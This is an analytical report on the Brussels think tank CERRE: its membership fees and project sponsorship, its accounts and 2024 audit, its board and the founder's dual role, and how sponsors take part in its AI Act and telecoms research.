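# CERRE: who funds it, who governs it and how it protects its independence

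## What CERRE is, who belongs to it and how it is paid

The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) is a think tank in Brussels. It publishes research on how governments should regulate technology, media, telecoms, energy and transport, and it brings officials, companies and academics together at events, many of them private. University professors lead the research. CERRE's members fund it, and they include regulators and the companies those regulators oversee. Companies and public institutions also pay extra towards particular projects.

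CERRE describes itself as independent, and its reputation for independence has a practical use. In CERRE's annual review for 2018, Florian Ermacora, head of the European Commission unit for wholesale electricity and gas markets, recalled that relying on CERRE studies had been very effective in the negotiations over new electricity market rules because of CERRE's "strong reputation for being independent and competent". CERRE chose to print the remark, so it is hardly a neutral assessment of the research. But it suggests why CERRE's funding matters, since a negotiator can use a CERRE study only as long as the other side doesn't think it was written to argue someone's case.

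A good part of CERRE's work is now on artificial intelligence. Five of the nine publications from April to July 2026 on its *Tech, Media, and Telecommunications* page have AI in the title. One of those five covers the rules for high-risk systems under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Companies that build or use such systems can join CERRE and sponsor its research.

### Founders and legal form

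Bruno Liebhaberg founded CERRE in 2010. He taught management at the Université Libre de Bruxelles and had earlier advised Commission President Jacques Delors on industry and research. According to *15 years of CERRE* (Liebhaberg, 2025), the original plan was for companies and regulators to be members and talk to the academics, which would keep the research relevant to people who run markets and people who make policy. Liebhaberg also wanted one body to cover energy, telecoms and transport because he expected these sectors to converge. He notes that digital regulation did not yet exist as a field.

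Thirteen organisations joined at the start. Todesco, in *Bocconi among the founders of CERRE*, a notice from Bocconi University in Milan, named them all:

- Seven network operators: Veolia (a French water and waste group), Belgacom, Telenet and Mobistar (Belgian telecoms), Fluxys (gas pipelines), Elia (high-voltage electricity) and Sibelga (local electricity and gas in Brussels).
- Four regulators: CREG (Belgian energy), BIPT (Belgian post and telecoms), Ofcom (British communications) and the Office of Rail Regulation (British railways).
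- Two universities: Bocconi and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel.

Six of the seven operators were Belgian, and the national regulators of five of them were also founders. BIPT supervised the three telecoms companies, and CREG supervised Fluxys and Elia. Regulators and the companies they regulated therefore paid into the same association from the start. This can be read either as a safeguard, since each side can watch the other, or as a reason for unease, since the two sides get comfortable with each other.

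CERRE is an ASBL, the ordinary Belgian form of non-profit association. It can make a surplus but cannot pay that surplus out to its members. Companyweb's *Informatie over CERRE*, an entry in a Belgian company database, gives 19 March 2010 as the founding date. (In the 2021 version of its "Policy on Transparency and Independence", CERRE called itself an AISBL, the international variant of the form. The auditor's report on the same year has ASBL, as does the current policy.)

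### Who belongs

In its first years, CERRE's members came from what it calls network industries, meaning businesses that run on pipes, cables, rails or grids. In 2018 it reported more than 50 members, named Facebook and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, as new ones, and linked their arrival to a shift in its research towards online platforms. Uber joined as CERRE widened its railway work to transport in general. CERRE presented these joint changes in research and membership as a success. A sceptic would point to them first, because it is unclear whether the new research attracted the members or the members influenced the research.

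The total seems to have held steady for a while after that: CERRE's *Impact & Figures* for 2020 has "close to fifty members". Four categories of organisation may now apply, according to CERRE's *A unique European think tank*:

- national regulatory authorities;
- companies that operate in CERRE's sectors or feel the effects of regulation there;
- other public or private institutions;
- universities and academic research centres.

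CERRE's *FAQs* include competition, consumer protection and privacy authorities among the regulators invited to join. These are the authorities that technology companies are most likely to face in a dispute. Companies can join if regulation in one of these sectors affects them, even if they don't run a network or a platform. This makes the category wide, since the AI Act affects a great many firms.

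CERRE's members come and go, so each member's name needs a date. Facebook, now Meta, joined in 2018, but that does not establish that it is a member today. Booking.com was listed among the members on CERRE's technology page in August 2026. Taking part in a CERRE event is not evidence of membership. Guests at its online debates in 2020 included Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Brad Smith of Microsoft and five European Commissioners. Facebook had joined two years earlier, but the presence of Smith and the Commissioners does not show that Microsoft or the Commission was a member.

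*Shaping policy and regulation for competitive and green democracies*, CERRE's current membership brochure, lists contact with policymakers as the first benefit of joining, ahead of anything to do with research. CERRE offers off-the-record roundtables, breakfasts and dinners where members can hear how officials are thinking, put their own view and "anticipate shifts in direction early". The most senior guests include prime ministers, ministers and commissioners. Members can also propose research projects, see findings early, speak at conferences and join a project's steering committee, which follows the research and comments on drafts. A company might reasonably pay for the dinners alone. This is good for CERRE in one respect, because a member with no interest in skewing a report still has a reason to renew. But it also means CERRE sells access to the same officials its reports are meant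 to inform.

Formally, regulators and companies have the same representation and rights, and CERRE's *About us* states that each member has an equal role in identifying research priorities. The amounts members pay differ considerably.

### Membership fees and project sponsorship

CERRE has two regular sources of income. The first is an annual membership fee, which CERRE also calls core funding. The fee depends on the member's category and size. The General Assembly, the meeting of all members, approves the fee scale each year, according to CERRE's current independence policy.

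The second stream is project sponsorship, a separate payment towards a particular piece of research. CERRE sets the price based on the project's format and the number and size of the sponsors. Companies and public institutions sponsor projects, but regulators do not.

The rule against sponsorship by regulators protects them, because an energy regulator that paid for a study of energy regulation could be accused of buying support for its own decisions. It also means that all the sponsorship comes from companies and other institutions. Companies pay fees as well, so regulators can provide only part of the fees and none of the sponsorship, whatever their voting rights. They may still take part in the research. CERRE's *Impact & Figures* for 2021 mentions national regulators on the steering committee of a report on electricity and gas, alongside energy companies with very different views.

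Membership fees are less of a risk to CERRE's independence than sponsorship. A fee is not tied to any report, so a member that dislikes one conclusion has already paid for the year, whereas a sponsor pays for work on a subject it has chosen to support. Fees still carry some risk, because a member can leave and CERRE has a reason to keep a large company's fee.

The 2018 review gives the clearest indication of how much members pay. Membership contributions fell into two bands, from €20,000 to €55,000 per member and above €55,000, while project contributions ran from €5,000 to €20,000 per member. Some members must have paid less than the lower membership band, because fifty members paying €20,000 each would have brought in €1 million, and fees that year came to €817,667. The universities are the most likely to have paid less.

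A fee of €55,000 was 4% of CERRE's income in 2018, and sponsoring one project at €20,000 would have raised that share to about 5.5%. CERRE could survive the loss of any one member paying that much. But the top band has no upper limit, and a company could sponsor several projects in a year, so the largest payer's share cannot be worked out from these figures.

### How the balance has shifted

CERRE published exact amounts for 2018 and a percentage for some later years. Multiplying the percentage by turnover gives an estimate in euros for those later years. Companyweb takes its turnover figures from CERRE's filed accounts, and its profit figures for 2021 and 2024 match the auditor's reports to the nearest euro.

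| Year | Total income | Share from fees | Membership fees | Project income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | €1,375,167 | 59.5% | €817,667 | €557,500 |
| 2021 | €1,667,266 | about 40% | about €0.67 million | about €1.00 million |
| 2023 | €2,561,114 | 47% | about €1.20 million | about €1.36 million |
| 2024 | €2,677,929 | 46% | about €1.23 million | about €1.45 million |

In the 2024 row, the fee share of 46% of total revenue comes from CERRE's current policy. Turnover was about €2.68 million, which puts fees at roughly €1.23 million. The remaining €1.45 million or so is project income, because the policy names no other source. The last two columns are approximate, since total revenue may include small items outside turnover. The 47% for 2023 comes from CERRE's earlier version of the same policy. The 40% is less certain than the other figures because CERRE wrote "around 40%" in 2021 without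 saying which year it meant.

Between 2018 and 2024, CERRE's income from fees grew by about half, while its project income multiplied by 2.6. Projects accounted for about two thirds of the €1.3 million increase in its annual income. Fees had been its main source of income, but by 2024 the main source was payments for particular pieces of research, which regulators do not make.

The swing towards projects was over by 2021. If the 40% is roughly right, fees were lower in 2021 than in 2018, and all of the growth between those years came from sponsorship. Since then, fees have grown faster than project income, so their share has gone back up. Nearly all of the overall growth since 2021 came in 2022, when turnover rose by 62% to €2,699,500, and it has stayed close to that level. CERRE is therefore more dependent on sponsors than it was in 2018 but probably less dependent than it was in 2021. The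 middle rows give little reason to expect this dependence to keep growing, although the first and last rows alone would suggest it.

The latest of these figures are for 2024. Liebhaberg calls 2025 "a year of growth and reflection" in CERRE's *Impact & Figures* for that year, but "growth" may not refer to income.

In the 2021 policy CERRE disclosed a charitable donation of €25,000 from DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google. The donation belongs to neither stream and equalled 1.5% of that year's turnover, about the size of a fee near the bottom of the 2018 membership bands. In the same year CERRE was working on the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that limits how the largest platforms may treat their rivals, and it counted this among the work that had most informed the EU institutions. As a rival of Google, DuckDuckGo had an obvious interest in that law. CERRE did not link the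 donation to any project, and the amount is too small to matter much, but a donor can have a commercial stake just as a sponsor can. According to its current brochure, CERRE remains open to donations.

### The accounts and the 2024 audit

CERRE is small, with the equivalent of 6.7 full-time staff in its 2024 accounts, according to Companyweb. Companyweb also gives a gross margin of €502,633, which is roughly CERRE's income minus its spending on outside goods and services. On a turnover of €2.68 million, that suggests outside spending of about €2.2 million, which would include events, rent and any fees to academics who are not on the payroll.

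An outside auditor checks CERRE's accounts. In CERRE's *Rapport du reviseur d'entreprises a l'organe de gestion* (2022), the auditor, Amaury Stas de Richelle, found that the 2021 accounts gave a true picture and added no reservation. The same auditor signed BE Audit's *Report the Registered Auditor to the Board*, dated 9 April 2025, which gave a qualified opinion on the 2024 accounts, meaning approval with an exception.

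The exception concerns a provision of €150,000 that CERRE booked in 2022. A provision is a sum that an organisation sets aside in its books for a future cost. It reduces equity, the value left after subtracting debts and other obligations from assets, even though no cash has gone out. Accounting rules allow a provision only for an identifiable cost that is likely or certain to arise. The auditor concluded that this one did not meet the legal conditions, so the accounts overstated CERRE's obligations and understated its equity by €150,000.

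The mistake made CERRE look poorer than it was. The auditor did not report missing money, invented income or an undeclared funder, and the exception does not affect the income figures in the table. The mistake probably mainly affected the 2022 result. If CERRE charged the whole provision against that year, as is normal, its real surplus was about €270,000 rather than the €120,218 it reported. That difference is material for members who vote on the fee scale. It is also fair to ask why the provision was still in the books two years later.

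The audit, though, is limited evidence for or against CERRE's independence. The auditor worked under a contract with CERRE, made what the report calls a limited assessment of risks, and gave no opinion on internal controls. The auditor's job was to establish whether the totals were right, not whether a sponsor's money affected a sponsor's report, so even a clean opinion would not have answered that question.

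CERRE could not live for long on its reserves if several large members or sponsors left at once. At the end of 2021 its equity was €1,432, after a profit of €79,555 that year, so it must have started the year about €78,000 below zero. By the end of 2024 equity had reached €218,594, or €368,594 with the disputed provision added back, but even the higher figure equals only about seven weeks of income. CERRE has to win most of its budget again every year from organisations that are free to stop paying.

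## Who governs CERRE: the board, the Director General and the academic directors

The organisations that pay for CERRE also elect its board. Under its bylaws (CERRE, 2021), members vote in the General Assembly, a board of directors decides on strategy and senior appointments, and a Director General runs the organisation from day to day. The English text of the bylaws is an unofficial translation with amendments up to 28 May 2021, and the French original prevails if the two conflict.

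### How members vote

The General Assembly meets at least once a year. It elects and dismisses board members, approves the accounts and the budget, and sets the membership fees on a proposal from the board. Companies, regulators and universities can vote, while other public and private institutions can attend without a vote.

CERRE's bylaws give companies and regulators the same combined vote, however many companies join. Each member of the larger group has one vote, and members of the smaller group share the same total equally. CERRE's founders included seven companies and four regulators, so under this rule each company would have had one vote and each regulator 1.75. The two founding universities would have had one vote each. Neither the companies nor the regulators could have won a majority without support from outside their own group.

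The rule protects regulators well if they attend. The fraction appears to depend on how many regulators belong to CERRE, so absent regulators lose their votes unless they give a proxy to another member, who can hold at most two.

The Assembly can set fees of up to €500,000 a year for a company, regulator or institution, and up to €10,000 for a university. A €500,000 fee would have been 19% of CERRE's income in 2024, so losing a member that paid that much would have been very hard for CERRE. In 2018 it would have been more than half of all fees, so probably no member paid close to that amount that year. If the categories pay different amounts, the fee scale also needs a majority of the votes cast by the two categories that pay most, almost certainly companies and regulators. At full attendance these two categories have equal votes, so companies need the support of at least one regulator to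 set the scale.

### The board and the claim of equal representation

The board decides on strategy, advises on the research programme, and appoints the Director General and the academic directors. It also settles the annual accounts and budget before they go to the Assembly, and adopts the yearly work plan, which the Director General and the academics draw up. Board members therefore have a say in what CERRE studies. The bylaws make the Director General and the Co-Directors solely responsible for publications, so board members have no formal say in CERRE's conclusions.

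The board can have between 6 and 16 members. They serve for three years, and the Assembly can re-elect them any number of times. At least two must come from a list the regulators propose, and the same number from a list the companies propose. The universities propose at least one more, and all three groups together propose at least one independent member. When a member leaves early, the board chooses a replacement from the same category, who serves until the next Assembly confirms or replaces them.

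CERRE's *Board of Directors* list had ten names in July 2026. It does not show which category each person represents, so the table groups them by the posts in their CERRE biographies. The table also shows the board from CERRE's 2018 review for comparison.

| Category | 2018 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | William Emery, chairman of Northern Ireland's utility regulator; Angelo Cardani, president of AGCOM (Italian communications); Annegret Groebel, Bundesnetzagentur (German networks) | Martijn Snoep, chairman of the ACM (Dutch competition and consumer authority); Garrett Blaney, commissioner at ComReg (Irish communications) |
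| Companies | Pascal De Buck, CEO of Fluxys; Pierre Messulam, SNCF Transilien (French rail); Steven Tas, Proximus (Belgian telecoms) | Lisa Monaco, President of Microsoft Global Affairs; Gina Nieri, Media for Europe (broadcasting); Francesco Del Pizzo, Terna (Italian electricity grid); Tim Meyerjürgens, CEO of TenneT Germany (electricity grid) |
| Academics | Kai-Uwe Kühn, University of East Anglia; Eric De Keuleneer, Université Libre de Bruxelles | Sean Ennis, University of East Anglia; Eric De Keuleneer, now emeritus |
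| Independent | Pascal Lamy, former head of the World Trade Organization | Pascal Lamy |
| Founder | Not on the board | Bruno Liebhaberg, Executive Chairman |

In its independence policy, CERRE promises regulators and companies "the same representation and rights". The Assembly's voting rule supports that claim, as did the 2018 board, which had three members from each side. The July 2026 board does not. The biographies of four members (Lisa Monaco, Gina Nieri, Francesco Del Pizzo and Tim Meyerjürgens) list company posts, while only two members (Martijn Snoep and Garrett Blaney) come from regulators.

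A count of four to two appears to break the bylaws' rule on identical numbers. Part of the gap comes from the recent departure of Clara Poletti, a former vice chair of the board whom CERRE now lists as a Senior Advisor. She sat on the Italian energy regulator ARERA until 2025, according to the Florence School of Regulation, and with her on the board the count would be four to three. One of the executives may hold a seat under another heading, or CERRE may have amended its bylaws since 2021.

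There is some sign that CERRE has amended its bylaws since 2021. That year it made the promise to "regulatory and corporate members", but its current policy refers to "regulatory and corporate/institutions members", and the board page also groups enterprises with institutions. Under the 2021 bylaws institutions had no vote and no list of candidates, so the current promise is wrong about them unless the rules have changed. Such a change still wouldn't explain why companies have twice as many seats as regulators.

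The imbalance could affect a vote. Board members have one vote each, with no weighting between groups, and the chairman decides ties, so four company executives and the chairman could carry a decision with five votes out of ten. But these four companies have little in common on most of what CERRE studies. A commercial broadcaster and Microsoft may want quite different digital rules, and the two grid operators may not care much about either. The four companies are more likely to agree on fees or the budget than on a research topic.

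Monaco's seat is particularly relevant to CERRE's work on AI because her job at Microsoft covers the company's policy on AI governance, cybersecurity and digital sovereignty. She joined Microsoft in 2025 after four years as US Deputy Attorney General. CERRE says its board consists of representatives of member organisations and independent members, so her presence is good evidence that Microsoft is now a member. She has one of the board's ten votes on CERRE's work plan, which includes research on laws Microsoft must obey.

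Regulators take some risk by sharing a board with companies they may have to investigate. Snoep's portfolio at the ACM includes competition cases. The ACM does disclose the CERRE seat in its list of Snoep's other positions.

### The founder as chairman and Director General

In 2018 William Emery, a regulator, chaired the board, and Liebhaberg, as Director General, answered to it without being a member. Emery stepped down in 2024 after 12 years as chairman, when his term at the Northern Irish regulator was about to finish. Martin Cave, CERRE's first Academic Director, left the board at about the same time, after his term as chair of the British energy regulator Ofgem. CERRE then announced that Liebhaberg had been elected Executive Chairman and would also remain Director General "until further notice". The new board appointments were subject to ratification by the Assembly that June.

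Bruno Liebhaberg does the Director General's job through a company, B. Liebhaberg S.A., as he already did in 2018. CERRE's biography of him still gave him both roles in July 2026, as did the author note under Liebhaberg (2026), *A New Mission Statement for a New Era*, from May. By then, CERRE had gone two years without naming a separate Director General.

The bylaws permit this arrangement. They allow the board to delegate daily management to one of its own members, and they allow CERRE to pay a chairman who also manages it. Ordinary board members are unpaid. An organisation with fewer than seven full-time staff also has practical reasons to rely on its founder, particularly when the chairman and a former Academic Director left together.

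Liebhaberg, the Director General, now chairs the board's meetings, which makes it difficult for the board to supervise him. The board appoints the Director General, sets the fee for the job, signs off on the year's management and can end the contract. It must also adopt a strategy, which the Director General proposes. The mission statement of May 2026 commits CERRE to "actively informing policy choices" and to a more global perspective. A board ought to test a strategic change like this, but Liebhaberg was chairing the board while also being best placed to propose the change.

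This matters for the research because the Director General's duties conflict. The Director General looks for new members, prepares the budget and shares responsibility for what CERRE publishes, so one who fears losing a large member has a reason to want a gentler report. Under Emery, a chairman with no part in fundraising could ask whether that had happened. None of the published documents shows that Liebhaberg has softened a report, but he is now the person who would normally look into a complaint that he had.

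CERRE created some possible checks when it combined the roles. It named Poletti and Lamy as vice chairs and set up a Strategic Committee within the board, where both would sit with De Keuleneer. Poletti was the strongest check on paper because she was a serving regulator and chaired the board of regulators at ACER, the EU's energy regulation agency. But she was not a complete outsider, since she had helped found CERRE, according to her ARERA biography. She has since left, and Lamy is now the only board member whose biography gives the title of vice chair.

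The biographies now show Lamy, De Keuleneer and the chairman, Liebhaberg, on the Strategic Committee. None of them is a regulator, and the other two have long-standing ties to Liebhaberg. Lamy was chief of staff to Jacques Delors at the European Commission, where Liebhaberg was an adviser, according to CERRE's biography of Pascal Lamy. CERRE's biography of Eric De Keuleneer places him at the Solvay Brussels School, where Liebhaberg taught until 2018. Both men were already on the CERRE board that took office in 2016. They may well be willing to contradict Liebhaberg, but members with more distance from him would do more to reassure outsiders.

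Calling Lamy an independent member also implies more independence than the bylaws require. They require only that independent members have relevant expertise and be proposed by the three voting groups, and they don't bar people with corporate clients. Lamy is a senior adviser at the Brunswick Group and vice-president of its European branch. Brunswick is a consultancy that advises companies on communications and public affairs, and its clients may include companies with an interest in the subjects CERRE covers.

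The formal powers to remove Liebhaberg vary a good deal:

- To replace him as chairman, the board seems to need only an ordinary majority. If all ten members vote and split evenly, his own vote decides.
- To end his contract as Director General, the board needs five sixths of the votes, or nine out of ten. He and one ally could block it. If he did not vote, any two of the other nine could.
- To remove him from the board altogether, the General Assembly needs a two-thirds majority. A fifth of the members can call a special meeting.

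The bylaws also require board members to declare a financial conflict of interest at the start of a meeting, and a decision on the fee paid to B. Liebhaberg S.A. looks like an obvious case. The board can demand to see all management files. But someone has to invoke these powers, and that is usually an independent chair's job. Appointing another Director General would solve most of the problem, and the phrase "until further notice" suggests that CERRE at least had this in mind in 2024.

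From 2018 to 2021, Liebhaberg was also the first chairman of the EU Observatory on the Online Platform Economy, which advised the Commission. Facebook and Snap joined CERRE in the year he took the post. In January 2021, while the Digital Markets Act was still a proposal, CERRE published a first assessment of it, which is listed among the publications on his biography page. Liebhaberg therefore chaired an EU body on platforms while running an organisation that platforms helped to fund, though this overlap doesn't show that any platform gained from it.

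### The academic leadership

Alexandre de Streel of the University of Namur is the Academic Director. CERRE lists five Co-Directors:

- Catherine Banet, University of Oslo
- Marc Bourreau, Télécom Paris
- Sally Broughton Micova, University of East Anglia
- Carlo Cambini, Polytechnic University of Turin
- Jan Krämer, University of Passau

De Streel, Bourreau and Krämer were already among the six joint academic directors in the 2018 review. CERRE has 28 research fellows below them, nearly all with university posts. Two work instead at research institutes, the Stockholm Environment Institute and the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies.

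These outside posts are a useful protection. A professor whose findings annoy a sponsor may lose future work from CERRE but will usually keep a university salary and has an academic reputation to look after. Zach Meyers, the Director of Research, may not have this protection, because CERRE appears to be his main employer. CERRE's *Leadership team* lists him with the Brussels management and gives no university beside his name.

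Under the bylaws, the Co-Directors assess the scientific merit of proposed projects and suggest improvements to draft reports, but they also prepare proposals to show to potential sponsors. A Co-Director who has helped to win a sponsor may be less willing to tell the research team that its draft is too favourable to that sponsor.

Sean Ennis is both a board member and a research fellow. His CERRE biography lists reports on the ownership of water companies (2019) and on data sharing for electric car charging (2022). As a board member he helps appoint the academic directors and set their pay, and as a fellow he does research under their leadership. Broughton Micova is a colleague of his at East Anglia. The conflict is modest, since his latest listed report is from 2022 and he has one of ten votes, but a director reviewing his work would know that he has a say in the director's appointment and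 pay.

Liebhaberg has more influence over these appointments than any other board member, because the board can appoint a Co-Director only on the Director General's proposal. The Director General also calls the Co-Directors' meetings and coordinates their work. Co-Directors are much harder to dismiss than to appoint, because the five-sixths rule that protects the Director General's contract also covers theirs. The four company executives and the chairman together would have just enough votes to appoint a new Co-Director, but not enough to dismiss one over an unwelcome report.

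## How a sponsored report is made and which rules protect its authors

Sponsors take part in a CERRE report from the choice of topic to the public launch. CERRE's independence policy describes this process and limits what sponsors may do, while its membership brochure offers much of the same access as a reason to join.

### From the choice of topic to the launch

Members suggest research projects and comment on the scope of proposed ones. CERRE says in its FAQs that they have "a central role in shaping" the work programme, along with the academics. A sponsor can therefore influence which questions CERRE asks. Under the policy, the academic leadership and the Director General make the final decision on every activity, so they can turn down a project designed to produce a convenient answer. They can do less about a subject that every likely sponsor would rather avoid. CERRE would have to pay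 for that study out of membership fees or drop it, and readers would not notice the omission.

Sponsors then join the steering committee, where they can press the authors to look harder at some issues than at others. The main limit on this pressure is that other sponsors may want something different. But CERRE says only that committees mix conflicting interests "most of the time", and its policy has no extra safeguard for when they don't.

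Committee members also supply data and case studies, and comment on the project's direction in workshops. A company can choose which figures to supply, and the policy has no rule about that. This matters most where public data are scarce. Feasey, Alexiadis and colleagues (2024) complained in *Ideas for the Future of European Telecommunications Regulations* that the European Commission publishes data on network coverage but not on how many networks compete in a given area. For retail prices, they could use a Commission study instead of depending on the operators' figures.

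Sponsors influence the text most directly by commenting on drafts. The research team must consider every comment but may reject any of them. This right to reject comments is the most important protection authors have, but it is hard for outsiders to check because the policy does not require CERRE to publish the comments or the replies. The duty to consider every comment also favours whoever writes the most, and a company with a large policy department can send longer and better-argued comments than a small regulator can.

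A senior academic reviews each piece of research for the soundness of its methods, analysis and recommendations. A good reviewer might catch a weak argument that a sponsor had persuaded the authors to include, but only if the review comes after the sponsors' comments. The policy does not specify the order of these steps or whether the reviewer can stop publication, as a journal's editor could on a reviewer's advice.

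The published report then names the organisations that supported it, so readers can judge for themselves, but this disclosure comes too late to restrain anyone during the drafting. Steering committee members are offered speaking slots at the launch, when a sponsor can no longer change the text but can still influence how officials receive it. CERRE's *The Future of European Telecommunications* (2024), the event page for the telecoms report, lists eleven speakers. Five came from organisations that had supported the report: Amazon Web Services, Telecom Italia, Deutsche Telekom, Microsoft and the Belgian regulator BIPT. Three were from CERRE, and the other three were Enrico Letta, a Commission official and a Hungarian diplomat. CERRE promises in its policy to give space to different viewpoints at events, but none of the listed speakers represented a consumer organisation.

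### What has changed since 2021

Most of these rules were already in the 2021 policy in nearly the same words. Since 1 October 2021 CERRE has also required its academics to declare conflicts of interest, and it prints a disclosure statement in a report "when necessary". The changes of substance are these:

- The 2021 text promised a peer reviewer "from the CERRE community". The current text drops those words, which allows an outside reviewer but does not require one.
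- In 2021 the right to reject comments belonged to "the academics". It now belongs to "the research teams", which can include CERRE's own staff.
- The general rule on final decisions used to name the academic directors and CERRE's "leadership team". It now names the academic leadership and the Director General, which leaves out the other managers.
- In 2021 CERRE argued that a varied membership stopped any one member from dominating the volume of studies it commissioned. It now also relies on mixed steering committees, and concludes that "no member is able to influence the completion and contents of our activities".
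- CERRE no longer promises an overview of its funding in the annual report.

The second change helps authors slightly, while the last clearly leaves readers worse off. The new claim about influence goes too far. CERRE invites sponsors to comment on drafts because it thinks their comments improve the reports, so it must expect them to have some influence on the contents. It could reasonably claim that no member can *dictate* a conclusion.

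### Who has the last word, and who may talk to the authors

The policy and the brochure differ on two points. Under the policy, the academic project lead, the Academic Director or Co-Directors, and the Director General make the final decision on a project's content and results. In the brochure, CERRE tells members that final content and recommendations "rest solely with the academic authors".

The two can be reconciled if the brochure, which is addressed to members, means only that members don't decide. The project lead will normally be one of the authors. Alternatively, the authors might decide what to recommend while the directors decide whether the work is good enough to publish, but the policy gives the directors and the Director General a say over "content and results", which is more than a veto on quality. The difference matters because the policy would let a sponsor that fails to persuade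 the authors complain to the Director General, who also has to recruit members, whereas the brochure would rule this out.

The policy and the brochure also differ on how academics and sponsors communicate. According to the policy, communication is "exclusively conducted through the think tank's staff", but the brochure states that members who join a steering committee can "engage directly with the academic authors".

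Most likely, staff arrange and attend the meetings, and sponsors speak to the authors there. This would fit the telecoms report, whose authors say they benefited from discussions "over many months" with the members who sponsored it. Such meetings give real protection, because a company has to make its case in front of rivals and regulators. A private phone call to a professor would be much worse, and perhaps the policy is meant to prevent that. If so, "exclusively" is the wrong word, and CERRE should say that sponsors may speak to authors only when staff are present.

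CERRE's staff cannot protect an author from sponsors when that author is also on the staff, and the policy has no rule for this situation. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), which Amazon and Microsoft supported, criticised parts of the AI Act. Meyers is the Director of Research and also the brochure's contact for technology and telecoms organisations that want to join, and so recruits technology companies while writing about the laws that apply to them. The two co-authors hold university chairs and could object to a change made to please a sponsor.

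### The AI Act Implementation Forum

CERRE set up the AI Act Implementation Forum to bring companies, regulators and academics together on how to apply the AI Act. *AI Act Implementation Forum* (2025) presents the Forum's first two papers, a legal one by Pierre Larouche and a technical one by Daniel Schnurr. Schnurr's paper, *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), covers transparency and accuracy. Meyers and colleagues followed with another paper in November 2025. CERRE returned to the subject in June 2026 with Schnurr's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, which belongs to a separate series, the Regulatory Labs.

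| Paper | Companies and other organisations named | Regulators named |
|---|---|---|
| Schnurr, February 2025 | Amazon, Booking.com, Microsoft, Mozilla, Tata Consultancy Services | IBPT (the French abbreviation for BIPT), EETT (Greek telecoms and post) |
| Meyers and colleagues, November 2025 | Amazon, Microsoft, Tata Consultancy Services | IBPT |
| Schnurr, June 2026 | Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft | None |

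All three papers open with a statement that CERRE completes its research "in accordance with the strictest academic independence". The two from 2025 add that the project "received the support and/or input of" the listed members, who "bear no responsibility for the contents of this report". Regulators do not pay for projects, so IBPT and EETT presumably gave advice, but the phrase "and/or" does not make clear whether each company gave money, advice or both. Both 2025 papers print biographies of the authors near the front, with no separate statement of their interests.

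The June 2026 paper credits "several CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com, and Microsoft", so its list of supporters is incomplete. CERRE's policy is to "always list the names" of organisations that supported a project and sat on its steering committee. CERRE might reply that a Regulatory Lab has no steering committee, since members, regulators, EU institutions and civil society groups discuss each draft under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. That is a wider group than the named supporters of the 2025 papers. Even so, readers can't tell from the paper who else supported it.

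The sponsors' interests conflict on some questions. Anyone who builds a high-risk AI system wants detailed information from the suppliers of its parts, and the suppliers want to protect their trade secrets. Amazon and Microsoft compete to supply AI models through their cloud services, while Booking.com is more likely to be a customer. But a mixed committee gives little protection on questions where the companies agree. All three companies behind the November paper have reason to prefer lighter or more flexible duties, and only IBPT was there to present a regulator's view.

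Two documents from the debate on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, are evidence of what the industry wanted. One is a press release in which the Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025) criticised the Commission's draft guidelines. The other, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, is an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register. Neither is a statement by a named CERRE sponsor, so they do not show what Amazon or Microsoft asked for.

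The first point of comparison is the computing threshold. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations). BSA objected that a rigid threshold creates legal uncertainty. The unsigned submission proposed raising the limit to 10²⁶, with a test of capabilities as an alternative. Meyers and colleagues also recommend that the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, reconsider the thresholds. But some of their reasons would lead to stricter rules. They warn that a small model trained with the help of a large one may inherit its risks and still fall below the limit. They also see advantages in counting a model's users, which would be unlikely to exempt a company with as many customers as Microsoft.

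Meyers and colleagues' views on model platforms are less convenient for two of their sponsors, Amazon and Microsoft. They find it surprising that the Act barely deals with platforms that offer other companies' models, such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure catalogue. They think platforms could help spread warnings about serious incidents, and they want every company in the chain to have duties to share information, which could mean new work for both sponsors. They also doubt that a platform should count as the provider of a model it merely hosts, a position close to what the unsigned submission asked for.

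The June 2026 work, as summarised in CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), recommends that information pass between companies that already have a contract with each other, because the builder of a high-risk system may not be able to identify every supplier further up the chain. This could help or burden Microsoft. It would spare distant suppliers a lot of requests, but as Schnurr explains, a builder who gets a model through a cloud service often has a contract only with the cloud company, so more of the requests would go to companies like Microsoft.

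### The 2024 telecoms report

Ten authors wrote the report on the future of European telecoms rules, and twelve CERRE members supported it:

- Five regulators: ARCEP (France), Agcom (Italy), BIPT (Belgium), ComReg (Ireland) and Ofcom (Britain).
- Three telecoms operators: Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Telecom Italia.
- Four technology companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Huawei and Qualcomm.

The statement at the front uses the same "support and/or input" wording and adds that the views are "solely those of the authors in a personal capacity". The introduction describes both regulators and companies as sponsors. The regulators may not have paid, because the 2021 policy used "sponsors" for any organisation that provided support and sat on the steering committee. In its press release, CERRE (2024) called the recommendations the authors' "independent vision".

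This committee was better balanced than the one for the November AI paper. Operators want more freedom in how they manage traffic on their networks, while Amazon and Microsoft depend on those networks to reach customers. National regulators' own powers were at stake, since the report considered whether to replace the main rules they apply. But all three operators are former state monopolies, and the committee included no smaller rival that rents access to their networks. It also included Huawei without its European competitors Nokia and Ericsson.

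Vodafone's *Towards an EU Connectivity Union*, a response to the Commission's 2024 consultation, is a useful comparison because Vodafone is not among the report's supporters. It shows what a large mobile operator wanted at the time, though Vodafone and the former monopolies may have different interests in how access to fixed networks is regulated.

| Subject | Vodafone | Feasey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
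| Mergers | Accept mergers between mobile operators in the same country | No fundamental change to competition law, but possibly a "more dynamic approach" to efficiency |
| Radio spectrum | Longer or perpetual licences, and no artificially high fees | Longer licences at no charge, which operators lose if they don't use the spectrum |
| Open internet rules | More flexibility, to allow new 5G services | The rules may hold back 5G services, so the EU should possibly adapt them |

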